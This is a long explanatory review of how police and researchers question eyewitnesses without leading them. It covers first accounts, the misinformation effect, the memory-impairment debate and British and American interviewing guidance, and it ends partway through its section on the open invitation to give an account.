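# Interviewing Eyewitnesses Without Leading Them: First-Account Protocols, the Cognitive Interview and Automated Interviewers

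## What a first witness interview is for and how its results are measured

In an eyewitness interview, an investigator asks someone who saw an event what they remember of it. Police officers conduct most of these interviews, often within minutes of a crime and well before anyone takes a formal statement. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how an interviewer's questions change a witness's answers.

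Suppose a customer saw a shop robber for perhaps twenty seconds, and the officer who arrives has just heard on the radio that a man in a baseball cap was running down a nearby street. If the officer asks, "What was the person wearing?", the customer might mention only a dark jacket. If the officer asks, "Was the person wearing a baseball cap?", the customer might say yes. The robber may have worn one, or the customer may have only a vague picture of a covered head and agree because they assume the police know something. Someone who later reads "baseball cap" in the officer's notebook can't tell which happened, so what seem to be two sources for the cap may be only one.

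The cap is a *target*, an answer the interviewer has before the witness gives it. Any effect of the target on what the witness reports is *steering*, whether or not the officer intended it. How can an interviewer get as much correct information as possible from a witness without steering, and how could an outsider check that the interviewer had done so? These questions used to apply only to human interviewers, but they now also apply to online forms, scripted chatbots and language models, which can compose their own questions during the conversation.

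### Three interviews with different jobs

A witness first gives an *initial account*, at the scene or soon after the event, sometimes by phone to a call handler. The College of Policing's *Introduction to initial accounts* (2020), which is guidance for British police, advises officers to get only what they need to protect people and property, look for the offender, secure evidence, work out whether there was an offence and judge whether anyone is still at risk. Officers should leave further detail for the formal interview. If it emerges partway through that the witness may be a suspect, the officer should stop and caution them.

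Police conduct a *prelineup interview* before an identification procedure, which tests whether the witness recognises a suspect. In the United States, that procedure is usually a photo array, in which the suspect's photograph appears among those of five "fillers", people the police know to be innocent. The interviewer must obtain a description of the culprit in the witness's own words and record the viewing conditions, such as distance, obstructions and time in view. The interview has to come before the photographs because a witness who has just studied six faces can no longer describe the culprit from memory of the event alone.

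Police also build the array from that description. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Eyewitness Identification* (2025) advises them to choose fillers who match it, since it reflects what the witness remembers. The guide illustrates the danger of using fillers who don't match with the case of Uriah Courtney, who served eight years of a life sentence before DNA evidence excluded him. Two witnesses had described a man with a goatee. Only two of the five fillers had any facial hair, Courtney's goatee was the most conspicuous, and both witnesses picked him.

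The American Psychology-Law Society, a professional body for psychologists who work on legal questions, added the prelineup interview to its recommendations in 2020 and asked police to document it, ideally on video. Police practice varies. For *Nationwide Survey of Policies and Practices in Eyewitness Identification*, Amendola, Valdovinos Olson and colleagues (2025) asked US police agencies what officers must establish before they show a photo array. Of the about 85 agencies that answered, 64% require officers to establish the witness's distance from the culprit or any obstruction, and the same share require them to establish how long the witness saw the culprit. Only 41% require officers to ask whether the witness has already searched for the culprit online.

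The *full investigative interview* comes later, usually in a quieter place, and aims to collect everything the witness can remember. *The Segmented Interview* (2025) describes the standard form under PEACE, an interview model that began in the United Kingdom and has spread to Scandinavia, Australia and New Zealand. The interview begins with *free recall*, in which the witness gives an uninterrupted account in as much detail as possible. The interviewer then asks questions, because even truthful people leave out details that do not come to mind or seem too trivial to mention.

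On the street, the first two interviews often happen as one. Suppose a colleague is already holding a man two streets from the shop. The officer may want a showup, in which police present a single detained person to the witness. Of the agencies that answered Amendola and colleagues' question about this, 74% require a description before a showup. That description and the initial account then come from the same two-minute conversation. If the officer introduced the detail of a cap, it becomes part of both the search and the record against which everyone will later compare the detained man.

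### What memory can supply

Psychologists divide remembering into three stages. In *encoding*, the witness takes in part of the event. A customer who stared at a robber's gun may never have noticed the robber's shoes, and no question can recover a detail that was not encoded. During *storage*, the memory fades and can mix with whatever the witness hears, reads or imagines afterwards. In *retrieval*, the witness recalls the event, and what they recall depends heavily on the prompt. The National Academies compare the witness to an instrument that records, recovers and reports events. They add that wrong testimony usually comes from an honest failure of vision or memory, which the witness reports with confidence, and seldom from deceit.

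Recall is partly reconstruction. A witness to a robbery retrieves fragments and fills the gaps with knowledge of how robberies usually go, a bystander's remark, or something the officer's question implied. The filled-in parts may feel no different to the witness from the rest.

Quigley-McBride and Blackall (2025), in *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity*, credit the psychologist Gary Wells with distinguishing between estimator variables, which the legal system can't control, such as the lighting or the witness's eyesight, and system variables, which it can, such as the interviewer's questions.

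Timing is largely a system variable too. An early interview takes place before much of the memory has faded and before the witness has discussed the event with other customers or read about it in the local news. But it helps only if the interviewer does it well. According to *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* (2014), a proper interview later generally cannot repair the damage done by a biased one, because the witness will be reconstructing the event from a memory that now includes the first interview.

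### Open, closed and leading questions

An *open question*, such as "Tell me what happened," lets the witness choose what to report. A *closed question* is one the witness can answer with yes, no, one of the options offered or a single detail. A *leading question* suggests an answer or assumes a detail the witness has not mentioned.

"What was the person wearing?" restricts the topic to clothing but lets the customer choose the details, so it is fairly open. Researchers who code interviews often class such what-and-who questions separately, as "probing" questions. "Was the person wearing a baseball cap?" is closed. It is also leading if the customer can guess from it which answer the officer expects, which is easy when the officer is the first to mention a cap. "What colour was the baseball cap?" is outright leading.

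According to *A critical analysis of gender-based violence reporting and evidence building applications*, a review of reporting apps, open questions bring longer and more accurate answers than yes/no or forced-choice questions and give interviewers less opportunity to convey their expectations.

### Counting what a witness gets right

To compare two ways of interviewing, researchers need a score. They start from an event whose contents they know and list every detail that a witness could report: the jacket, its colour, the number of shots, the words at the till. Then they sort each statement in the witness's account. A *correct detail* matches the list. An *error* is a real detail that the witness reports wrongly, such as a blue jacket that was in fact green. A *confabulation* has no counterpart in the event at all, such as an accomplice who never existed. Two ratios follow:

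Accuracy = correct details ÷ (correct details + errors + confabulations)

Completeness = correct details ÷ all scoreable details in the event

Suppose the robbery contains 100 scoreable details and the customer reports 40 of them correctly, along with three errors and two confabulations. Accuracy is 40 ÷ 45, or 88.9%, and completeness is 40 ÷ 100, or 40%. Either measure can change without the other, as some invented accounts of the same robbery show.

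| Account | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy | Completeness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The customer's account | 40 | 5 | 88.9% | 40% |
| Longer, equally accurate | 56 | 7 | 88.9% | 56% |
| Longer, less accurate | 55 | 12 | 82.1% | 55% |
| A few safe details | 10 | 0 | 100% | 10% |

In the second row, completeness is much higher and accuracy is unchanged, but the police have seven false details to chase instead of five, so the method is not a pure gain. If the account in the third row contains everything in the customer's, the method added 15 correct details and 7 wrong ones. Only about 68% of the new details are then accurate, which an investigator would not guess from the overall figure of 82%. Whether the extra details are worth the added errors depends on how they will be used. Early in a search, 15 more correct details may well justify some wasted effort, but a false detail in a description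 can affect the makeup of a lineup.

Real methods show the same pattern. The cognitive interview uses memory aids and witness-led questioning to increase recall without supplying content. MacDonald (2011), in *A Field Study of Police Officers' Use of the Cognitive Interview*, cites a 2010 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by Memon, Meissner and Fraser. Compared with control interviews, the cognitive interview raised the number of correct details by 1.20 standard deviations but also raised the number of incorrect ones by 0.24, which is still a very good trade-off.

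Scores also depend on how precise an answer must be to count as correct. Witnesses who want to be right can give vaguer answers. "Between 20 and 30" is more likely to be correct than "about 26", but it is less useful to a patrol. A scorer who accepts the vague answer will report higher accuracy than one who requires the precise one, so percentages from studies with different scoring rules are not comparable.

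### How police question witnesses in practice

Studies of formal interviews agree fairly well. Snook and Keating (2011), in *A field study of adult witness interviewing practices*, coded 90 witness interviews from one Canadian police organisation for the types of question asked and the interviewer's share of the talking. Officers asked mainly closed and probing questions. In 89% of the interviews the officer broke the "80-20 rule", a rule of thumb that the interviewer should do only a fifth of the talking. According to Police1's *Study*, a summary of the findings for police readers, about 6% of the questions were open, though the researchers thought 20 to 30% would be right, and officers did roughly 36% of the talking. In 16% of the interviews the officer used more words than the witness. Officers also showed good practice by often asking for a free narrative, rarely interrupting and mostly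 avoiding leading questions.

The 6% figure needs careful interpretation, because an officer who begins with "Tell me what happened", listens for ten minutes and then asks thirty short questions would score about 3% while doing much of what the textbooks recommend. The finding on officers' share of the talking is harder to explain away, and it recurs in other research. In *Police Victim and Witness Interviewing in a Northern Canadian Territory*, Chenier, Milne and colleagues (2022) found that officers broke the 80-20 rule in 18 of 20 interviews with Indigenous victims and witnesses, although they asked for a full account in all 20. Older studies that MacDonald reviews found similar or worse results. In 11 recorded interviews from the 1980s, officers asked roughly three open questions per interview and interrupted an average of 7.5 seconds after asking one.

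First accounts were much harder to study before police wore body cameras, because a written statement preserves the witness's answers and not the officer's questions. In *He was just your typical average guy*, Dalton, Milne and colleagues (2020) searched 2,095 recordings from one UK force and found 95 in which an officer asked a witness to describe a suspected offender. The officers asked 556 questions. The researchers classed 281 of these, just over half, as inappropriate, including 126 leading questions, nearly 23% of the total. One officer asked, "All IC1, all white, all white skinned?" (IC1 is a police code for white). In another recording, a witness offered to describe the man in the back of a car, and the officer cut in to ask whether he was white. Officers interrupted about twice per recording. In 28 recordings they questioned between two and five witnesses together, and in 14 of those,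 several officers were present and could perhaps have separated the witnesses. The recordings contained 700 details about 207 people, an average of 3.4 each, nearly always including gender.

Leading questions look rare in the Canadian interviews but common in the British street interviews. Some of that difference may come from the coding, since the two teams used different schemes and Dalton and colleagues looked only at the part of each interview about appearance. If the difference is real, leading questions are concentrated in the first account, which later interviews cannot undo.

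Dalton and colleagues also found that open and other appropriate questions brought out more information than inappropriate ones. But the officers chose their own questions, and an officer may well fall back on "Is he white?" because the witness has stopped offering information. In that case, the thin answers are as much a cause of the poor questions as a result of them.

### Why most of the evidence comes from filmed events

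None of these field studies reports accuracy or completeness, because both ratios require a list of what happened, and nobody has one for a real robbery. Researchers therefore use mock witnesses, volunteers who watch a film or a staged incident and then answer questions about it. The researchers know what the volunteers saw, and they can randomly assign them to different styles of interview to test whether poor questions cause answers with little detail. The College of Policing acknowledges that most of the research behind its guidance comes from laboratory studies like these, in settings it calls "necessarily artificial".

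The artificiality of mock-witness studies affects their results in ways that researchers can partly measure. Mock witnesses are safe, and their mistakes send nobody to prison. MacDonald cites an earlier meta-analysis of 55 comparisons in which people recalled more correct details from live events than from videos, and more still if they had taken part. Dalton and colleagues cite a 1994 comparison by Lindsay and colleagues, in which descriptions from real crimes nearly always gave the culprit's gender and rarely the weight. Descriptions of staged crimes did not follow that pattern.

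Quigley-McBride and Blackall report that lighting, viewing time, the presence of a weapon and a difference in race between witness and culprit have robust effects in experiments but uneven ones in real cases. They attribute this partly to poor records. Police files contain little about viewing conditions, and what they do contain often comes from the witness's own recollection. Better prelineup interviews would help researchers study these effects, as well as helping detectives.

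An accuracy of 88.9% in a film study therefore cannot be used to estimate how accurate a frightened shopkeeper will be. The difference between two ways of asking is more reliable, because both groups of volunteers watched the same film in the same comfortable conditions. Applying that difference to real witnesses still assumes that fear, or a long wait for the police, does not change which way of asking works better, and a film study cannot establish that.

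## How wording and feedback change what witnesses report

Much of the research with filmed events concerns the *misinformation effect*, in which witnesses report false details they encountered after the event. An interviewer can pass on such details without stating anything false, because questions contain assumptions and witnesses notice how the interviewer reacts to their answers.

### A verb, a barn and the word "the"

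Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars had been going, varying only the verb in the question. The students' estimates averaged 40.8 mph when the question said the cars "smashed into" each other, 39.3 for "collided", 38.1 for "bumped", 34.0 for "hit" and 31.8 for "contacted". The real speed affected the estimates much less. Four of the films showed staged crashes at known speeds, and the students put a 20 mph crash at 37.7 mph and the two 40 mph crashes at 39.7 and 36.1. They had very little idea of the speed, so the verb could easily sway their estimates.

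That experiment does not establish that anyone's memory changed, since a student wavering between 30 and 40 might pick 40 because "smashed" hints at it. Loftus and Palmer ran a second experiment, in which 150 students watched one film. Fifty students got the "smashed" question, fifty got "hit" and fifty got no question about speed. A week later all of them answered new questions, including whether they had seen any broken glass, though the film contained none. In the "smashed" group, 34 students correctly said no and 16 said yes, compared with seven yes answers in the "hit" group and six in the group not asked about speed. Students who had given higher speeds were also more likely to report glass, but that explains only part of the difference. Among students with similar speed estimates, "smashed" still raised the rate of yes answers by about 12 percentage points on average.

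"Smashed" exaggerates a collision that did happen, but Loftus (1975), in *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report*, went on to test questions that assumed something plainly false. After watching a film of a car accident, half of 150 students estimated the speed of a white sports car "when it passed the barn while traveling along the country road", though the film showed no barn. The other half got the same question without the mention of a barn. A week later, 17.3% of the first group said they had seen a barn, against 2.7% of the second. A student trying to work out the car's speed has little reason to check whether there was a barn.

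In another of these experiments, students watched eight demonstrators disrupt a class, then answered a questionnaire that referred to either "the four demonstrators" or "the twelve demonstrators". A week later, students who had read "four" recalled an average of 6.40 demonstrators, and those who had read "twelve" recalled 8.85. Only 10% of each group gave the number they had read, and the difference remained when Loftus excluded those students. Most of the others seem to have moved toward the number they had read without repeating it. Searching a witness's answers for the interviewer's own words would miss this kind of steering.

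Loftus compared questions that assume an object with questions that merely ask about it, using five objects that did not appear in a film. Some students got questions that assumed the object, such as "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" Others got a direct question, such as "Did you see a school bus in the film?", and a third group got neither. When all of them answered the direct questions a week later, the rates of false yes answers were 29.2% in the first group, 15.6% in the second and 8.4% in the third. The difference between the second and third groups is small enough to be chance. If it is real, it applies to the officer outside the shop, because "Was the person wearing a baseball cap?" mentions a cap even though it doesn't assume there was one.

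Even the choice between "a" and "the" can lead a witness, because "the" implies that the object was there. Loftus and Guido Zanni (1975) showed 100 students a film of a multiple-car accident and asked half of them questions of the form "Did you see a broken headlight?" and the other half "Did you see the broken headlight?" When the object was not in the film, students wrongly answered yes to 15% of the "the" questions and 7% of the "a" questions. They also answered "I don't know" less often to the "the" questions.

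An assumption in a question can also lead witnesses to report something true. Loftus asked students how fast a car was going "when it ran the stop sign" in a film that did contain a stop sign. Later, 53% of them said they had seen the sign, compared with 35% of students whose question mentioned only the car's right turn. Even when an officer has good information, the extra reports produced by a leading question cannot confirm it, because they come from that same information.

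Interviewers often return to a point that matters to them. If their questions contain a false detail, repeating it makes witnesses more likely to report it. *The history of an idea*, a review of the field by Loftus, Sutton and colleagues (2025), describes a 1996 experiment by Mitchell and Zaragoza in which people watched a burglary and a police chase, then answered questions that contained false details, such as that the thief had a gun. The false details appeared either once or three times, and three exposures produced more false reports than one.

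### Answers the witness had to invent

In all these experiments the interviewer supplied the false detail. Witnesses can also make one up themselves when an interviewer insists on an answer. Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues (2023), in *Factors affecting the forced confabulation effect*, trace this research to a 1998 experiment by Ackil and Zaragoza. Participants watched nine minutes of a feature film and then answered questions, some about things that clearly had not happened. One group had to answer every question, guessing when in doubt, while the other answered only when certain. Later, everyone had to say which details they had seen in the film and which they had only talked about in the interview. People who had been forced to guess claimed to have seen some of the details they had made up.

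Witnesses can also come to remember whole incidents they were made to invent, though this takes longer. In a film that Chrobak and Zaragoza used in 2008, a camp counsellor stands up to make an announcement, loses her balance and knocks food off a table. The interviewer told participants, falsely, that a prank had caused the fall and made them describe what the prank was and who was behind it. After a week there was no robust sign of false memory, but after eight weeks participants were remembering the pranks they had made up. Chrobak and Zaragoza later suggested that such an invention lasts because it explains something the witness really saw, as the prank explains the counsellor's fall.

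Riesthuis and colleagues pooled the laboratory studies and confirmed that forcing people to invent answers leads to false memories, but the effect appeared mainly in experiments that compared different items within the same person, and much less clearly in those that compared separate groups. The wording of the questions may also contribute. If the suspect's shirt was plain, asking "What logo was on the suspect's shirt?" forces the witness to invent an answer, but it also implies that there was a logo. Some of the apparent effect of invention may therefore be the barn effect. An interviewer can avoid both effects by asking only about things the witness has already mentioned.

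An interviewer's response to an answer also affects what witnesses later report. Zaragoza and colleagues (2001), in *Interviewing Witnesses*, forced adults to make up answers about a video, then told them that some of these answers were correct and responded to others with a neutral "O.K." Although the participants knew at the time that they were inventing answers, a week later they had false memories of some of their inventions, more often of those the interviewer had confirmed. They were also more confident in the confirmed ones and more likely to bring them up in free recall a month or two later.

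### Praise, and news of other witnesses

Telling witnesses that they identified the right person can change how they remember making the identification. In *"Good, You Identified the Suspect"* (1998), Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield showed people a security video of a gunman and asked them to find him in a set of photographs that did not include him. All 352 participants picked someone, so all of them were wrong. The experimenter told some of them "Good, you identified the actual suspect", told others that the suspect was a different person, and gave the rest no feedback. When questioned later, the people who had heard the praise remembered having been more certain when they chose, having had a better view of the gunman and having chosen more quickly, although the praise came too late to affect any of these things. The effect was just as strong among people who said the praise had not influenced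 them as among those who said it had.

In a second experiment, Wells and Bradfield asked about certainty before giving feedback. This reduced the distortion, though some large effects remained. The result explains much of why it matters that an officer records the distance, the light and the length of the view before the lineup. A witness who is asked about these after choosing, and has just heard "good", may describe a clearer view than they had, and a court would take that description as a reason to trust the identification.

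An officer who moves between witnesses can also carry details from one to the next. In a 1997 experiment by Shaw, Garven and Wood, participants learned how another witness had supposedly answered a question before they answered it themselves. A wrong answer made them more likely to repeat it, and a right one made them more accurate. Witnesses pass details to each other too. Gabbert, Memon and Allan (2003) showed pairs of people films of the same crime from different viewpoints, each including details that the other lacked. The participants believed they had watched the same film. Of those who discussed the event with their partner, 71% later reported at least one detail that they could only have got from the conversation.

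Deferring to another witness is often sensible, since the other person may have stood closer. But the police want to know whether two people independently saw a cap, and once either has heard the other, their agreement can no longer show whether they did. The officers in the British body-camera recordings who questioned several witnesses together lost the chance to check this in the first minutes of the investigation.

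### Compliance, source confusion and changed memories

Suppose the customer in the shop now says that the robber wore a baseball cap, when he was in fact bareheaded. This could have happened in at least three ways. The customer may be *complying*, with no memory of a cap, because the officer seemed to know about one and it felt awkward or pointless to disagree. Or they may have *confused the source*, so that they remember a cap but the memory comes from the officer's question. Or the question may have *changed or blocked the memory* of the bare head, so that even the best interviewer could not help the customer retrieve it.

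In practice, these errors differ in whether they can be corrected. A customer who is only complying may retract the claim about the cap when someone neutral asks, or when the officer admits to guessing. One who has confused the source may be able to correct the mistake by thinking about where the idea of the cap came from. If the memory is gone, neither neutral questioning nor thinking about the source will help.

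The source monitoring framework, which Marcia Johnson and colleagues set out in 1993, explains source confusion by proposing that people infer a memory's origin from its qualities. Memories of real events tend to be rich in sights, feelings and surroundings, whereas memories of imagined ones contain more traces of the thinking that produced them. Anything that makes an imagined detail more vivid therefore makes it easier to mistake for a real one. Answering "What colour was the cap?" requires the witness to picture a cap, and on this account they may later mistake the imagined cap for one they saw.

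Loftus and Palmer proposed that information from the event and information from the question merge over time into one memory, and that the witness cannot tell which parts came from which source. Loftus and others later went further and argued that misinformation could overwrite the original memory. Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza objected in 1985 that the usual experiments could not establish this. In their own experiments, people saw slides of a maintenance man repairing a chair in an office with a tool such as a hammer. Some of them then read an account that called the tool a screwdriver. On the standard test, which offers a choice between the two tools, misled people choose the hammer less often. But this could happen even if the account changed no one's memory of the hammer. Loftus and Hoffman (1989) list other explanations: a witness may never have noticed the hammer and remember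 only the screwdriver from the account, may remember both and trust the account more, or may remember neither and guess.

To illustrate the objection with invented figures, suppose that 100 people read a neutral account, another 100 read one that mentions a screwdriver, and 40 in each group remember the hammer. In the neutral group, the other 60 guess and half of them are right, so 70 people choose the hammer. In the misled group, 20 of the other 60 remember reading about a screwdriver and choose it. The remaining 40 guess and half of them are right, so only 60 people choose the hammer. The misled group scores ten lower even though the misleading account made nobody forget the hammer.

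McCloskey and Zaragoza therefore removed the screwdriver from the test and offered a choice between the hammer and a wrench, which had been neither shown nor mentioned. People who remember only the screwdriver have to guess, like anyone else who doesn't remember the hammer. The misled group's score should fall only if misinformation has damaged memories of the hammer. The last row of the table covers the case where ten people in that group lost their memory of the hammer and remember a screwdriver instead.

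| Group of 100 | Correct on "hammer or screwdriver?" | Correct on "hammer or wrench?" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral account | 70 | 70 |
| Misled, no memories lost | 60 | 70 |
| Misled, ten memories lost | 50 | 65 |

McCloskey and Zaragoza ran six experiments with this modified test and found no significant difference between misled and control items. They concluded that there was no evidence of memory impairment.

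Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar (1985), in *The Fate of Memory*, replied that the test might not be sensitive enough. One reason to take them seriously is that, in the table, ten lost memories lower the score by only five, because half of the people who have forgotten the hammer guess it anyway. Tversky and Tuchin (1989), in *A Reconciliation of the Evidence on Eyewitness Testimony*, had people answer yes or no to each item separately instead of choosing between two. Misled people were worse at recognising the original item. Zaragoza and McCloskey answered that this brought the old ambiguity back, because people who never noticed the tool will say no to "hammer" if they remember reading "screwdriver", but will sometimes guess yes if they read a neutral account.

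The best evidence on this point comes from *Recognition performance level and the magnitude of the misinformation effect* (Payne, Toglia and Anastasi, 1994), which pooled 44 comparisons that used the modified test. Only 14 of the comparisons showed a significant effect individually, but the pooled results also showed one, with people recognising 71.7% of the items they had been misled about and 75.8% of the control items. If people who lose a memory still guess correctly half the time, this difference of about four points means that misinformation made them lose their memory of roughly 8% of the items. The true figure may be lower, since Payne and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may not have published results in the opposite direction. The effect was also larger where control performance was better, as would be expected, since witnesses who barely noticed an item have little memory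 of it to lose.

So misinformation probably does damage some memories, but much of the misinformation effect has other causes. McCloskey and Zaragoza never disputed that misleading questions produce false reports, and later research has confirmed that they do. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, a meta-analysis of experiments published between 1975 and 2025, covers 480 studies and 59,079 participants. On average, misinformation lowered accuracy by 0.735 standard deviations, which would put a typical misled participant below about 77% of those who were not misled. But the spread between effects was larger than the average effect, so the average is a poor guide to how a particular question will affect a particular witness. The meta-analysis attributes the effect to both memory and strategy, and suggests that it may be several related effects rather than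 one.

### Steering by choice of topic

An interviewer could avoid all of these problems and still steer the account by choosing what to ask about. Suppose the officer asks eight neutral questions about the robber's clothing and none about the car outside. Even if every answer is correct and the account scores well on accuracy, it will contain a lot about clothing and nothing about the car. A later reader may conclude that the customer did not see a car.

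The questions may also make the car harder to remember afterwards. Recalling some items from a group can weaken later recall of related items that nobody asked about, an effect psychologists call *retrieval-induced forgetting*. A common explanation is that related memories compete during recall, and the mind suppresses the competitors to reach the one it is searching for. Shaw, Bjork and Handal (1995) tested this by showing participants slides of objects at a crime scene, then questioning them repeatedly about some of the objects in a category. Participants later recalled those objects better, but recalled the other objects in that category worse than objects from a category they had not been asked about. On this evidence, the risk is greatest for details closely related to those asked about, so questions about the robber's jacket would be more likely to impair memory of his shoes than of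 the car.

It is much less clear how often questioning makes real witnesses forget the details they weren't asked about. Odinot, Wolters and Lavender (2009) repeatedly questioned people about part of a filmed event. The participants became more confident in the answers they had practised but did not forget the rest. MacLeod and Macrae (2001), who studied memory for descriptions of people, found forgetting when they tested participants soon after the questioning, but not when they tested them a day later. A formal interview usually takes place at least a day after the first account, so the forgotten details may well have returned by then. But police send a description to patrol cars within minutes and can't wait for those details to return.

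For now, failing to ask about a topic seems a more serious problem than weakening the witness's memory of it. An officer who asks only about the man in the cap will get no information about a second man, even if the customer still remembers him well.

### Warnings, "I don't know" and early recall

Young children and older adults are more suggestible on average. But Loftus and colleagues report that even people with highly superior autobiographical memory, who can recall their own past in extraordinary detail, accept misinformation as readily as anyone else. Interviewers therefore can't rely on picking out suggestible witnesses for extra care, and have to protect every witness's account through the way they conduct the interview.

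Warning witnesses about misinformation can reduce its effect on what they report. In *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect* (2014), Blank and Launay pooled experiments in which the warning came after the misinformation. According to Loftus and colleagues, these warnings cut the effect by nearly half on average, although in some experiments they did nothing and in others they eliminated it. Warnings about a specific detail work better than general ones. Warnings given before the misinformation also help, but the benefit fades after a long delay. The fifty-year meta-analysis also found that warnings given after the misinformation reduce the effect. In *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event* (2026), Smołka and Rubínová tested 309 participants who watched four similar surveillance missions and then had to remember one of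 them. A warning after the misinformation made participants less likely to accept the false details in a recognition test.

These results also bear on the dispute about memory change. A warning cannot restore a memory that no longer exists, so whatever part of the effect it removes must come from people who were complying, had mixed up their sources, or could still recall the original once they had a reason to try. This is encouraging for anyone who has to repair a poor first interview, but a specific warning requires someone to know what the misinformation was. An officer who doesn't realise that they introduced the cap won't warn anyone about it, and a colleague can't discover it from a notebook that records only the answers.

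Asking an open question later does not undo the effect of earlier misinformation. In *False memories and biased judgments for physical touch* (2026), participants who had received misinformation made more errors in free recall at a second test than at the first, and more than participants who had received no misinformation. The effects were small, but they appeared in free recall, the part of an interview that investigators tend to trust most.

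Telling witnesses that they may say "I don't know" reduces invented answers, because they no longer have to guess. Pezdek and colleagues compared people who had to answer questions about a filmed carjacking with people who could decline. Those who could decline but invented an answer anyway were more likely to repeat it later than those who had been forced to invent one, and Riesthuis and colleagues found the same pattern across studies. This is probably because people who choose to answer half believe what they say, whereas people who are forced to answer will say anything. Permission to decline is still worth giving, but a witness who has it can still give a wrong answer and may hold on to it more firmly.

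Recalling an event soon after seeing it can make a witness more suggestible. In *Recalling a Witnessed Event Increases Eyewitness Suggestibility* (2009), Chan, Thomas and Bulevich showed participants an episode of a television thriller. Half of them then answered questions about it while the other half played a computer game. Everyone then heard a summary that contained some false details and took a memory test. The people who had recalled the episode first reported more of the false details than the people who had played the game. This is surprising because recalling an event generally strengthens memory for it, and witnesses are more likely to notice a false detail when their memory hasn't faded.

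This result is called *retrieval-enhanced suggestibility*. It probably happens because the early questions show people which details matter, so they pay closer attention to those details in the summary and learn the false versions better. If an officer has just asked a witness about headgear, the witness may listen especially carefully when another customer mentions a cap.

Other experiments have found that early recall protects witnesses, but the fifty-year meta-analysis of nearly 2,000 effects found that recall between the event and the final test made no significant difference overall. That result is consistent with early recall helping in some conditions and harming in others. Early research also suggested that people resist blatant falsehoods, and that spotting one makes them more resistant to subtler ones, which is called an inoculation effect. Loftus (2025), in *Misinformation are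 people susceptible to blatant error?*, reports that O'Donnell and Chan could not replicate either finding.

Whether early recall helps seems to depend on whether the witness has a reason to doubt what they hear next. In *Testing Promotes Eyewitness Accuracy with a Warning* (2010), Thomas, Bulevich and Chan repeated the procedure but warned some participants, before the final test, that the summary might have been inaccurate. Among those warned, participants who had recalled the event early were more accurate than those who had not. People who recall an event early evidently keep the original details, but without a warning they report the newer version because nothing prompts them to question it.

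## Running the first interview in order

An officer taking a first account should collect what the witness remembers before they learn anything from other sources, and give them a reason to doubt what they learn afterwards. Three documents set out how to do this. The College of Policing's guidance for England and Wales deals only with initial accounts. *Eyewitness Evidence* (1999), from the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Department of Justice, covers the process from the emergency call to the lineup, with separate instructions for the "preliminary investigating officer" at the scene and the detective who follows up. In the third, written for the American Psychology-Law Society in 2020, Gary Wells and five other researchers recommend a prelineup interview. According to the announcement on Newswise, they want police to hold it as soon as possible after a crime.

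The documents agree on most points, but they are not independent. Wells led the 2020 paper and sat on the panel that planned the 1999 guide. A working group of 34 people, half of them from law enforcement, wrote that guide by agreeing on what they considered best practice. The Institute acknowledged that nobody had run studies to measure how much the procedures improve the evidence.

None of the three appears to have been revised. In July 2026 the College's pages showed only their original date, 24 November 2020. The Institute followed its guide with *Eyewitness Evidence: A Trainer's Manual for Law Enforcement* (2003), which gives a reason for each step, but Amendola and colleagues report that the Institute has never attempted a comparably thorough update. Of the agencies they surveyed, 11% said they had used the 1999 guide in the past decade to set or change their photo-array policy, and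 46% didn't know. The 2020 recommendations update a 1998 paper, and the prelineup interview was one of five additions.

### Before the account begins

Urgent needs come first. The Institute's list has the officer secure the scene, help anyone who is injured, find out where the culprit is, identify the crime and broadcast an updated description. Separating the witnesses comes two steps later. An officer who followed that order literally would broadcast a description from people who had just heard each other give it. In the shop, the officer needs only seconds to lead one customer away from the others before asking what the robber looked like.

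The College of Policing's *Witness separation* (2020) cites 16 studies of witnesses who discussed an event. In 14 of them, people exposed to another witness were significantly more likely to report things they had not seen. In the trainer's manual's example, the culprit is clean-shaven, but one witness wrongly mentions a beard within earshot of the others, and police may end up searching for a bearded man. The manual also suggests asking witnesses whether they have already talked to each other.

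Officers cannot always separate witnesses, for example in a street fight or when an officer is working alone. In these cases, the College suggests reminding each witness to report only what they saw themselves. A call handler can ask whether the caller is with someone who also saw the event and, if so, ask the caller to move away. Anyone who stays to support a witness must not be a witness too, and must not prompt the witness or answer for them.

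The officer then builds rapport, which has to be brief at a crime scene. The College of Policing's *Rapport building* (2020) draws on eight studies, seven of them laboratory experiments with university students or staff. On balance, the studies suggest that rapport increases both the amount and the accuracy of what people report, but they offer little guidance on how to build it. Every practitioner the College interviewed described rapport differently. Their advice included avoiding artificial small talk, such as asking about someone's favourite football team. The officer can give their name, explain what is about to happen and ask how the witness is. According to the trainer's manual, the answer to "How are you doing?" can also reveal shock, intoxication or medication that might affect the account.

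### Ground rules

Before the account starts, the officer should tell the witness that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer. The College of Policing's *Allowing uncertainty* (2020) cites three experiments in which students were more accurate when they were allowed to say this, particularly when they were questioned some time after the event. The benefit may therefore be smaller ten minutes after a robbery than in a formal interview a week later, but the instruction takes only a few seconds.

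Similarly, if a witness says an incident happened between two and three hours ago, the officer should not press for an exact time. When an operational decision requires a more specific answer, the College advises asking how sure the witness is and recording the vaguer answer as well. If the camera footage shows nothing at the specific time, a colleague will then know to search the rest of the hour.

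The Institute also says officers should caution witnesses not to guess and should avoid interrupting them, but it lists both rules only for the follow-up interview, not for the officer at the scene. This gap matters because a witness's guess at the scene can reach patrol cars before a detective gives the caution.

The College of Policing's *Clarifying sources of information* (2020) suggests asking witnesses to describe what they saw and heard themselves, not what others have told them since. If the source of a detail is unclear, the officer can ask, "Did you see this yourself?" The College rates the evidence for this guideline "Good", based on an analysis of 25 studies and two further studies, whereas it rates its evidence on rapport, separation and both open and leading questions "Moderate". But the studies tested warnings that a witness might have encountered misinformation. The committee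 that wrote the guidance judged that a question about sources would have a similar effect. The rating therefore supports the warning at the start more strongly than the later question. The committee also wanted officers to ask the question supportively, since it can easily sound like disbelief.

### The open invitation

The officer then asks the witness what happened and stays quiet until the witness has finished. One officer quoted in the College of Policing's *Witnesses' own words and open questioning* (2020) begins with "I know you contacted the police earlier – tell me why?" This acknowledges the witness's call without revealing anything the police have learned since.

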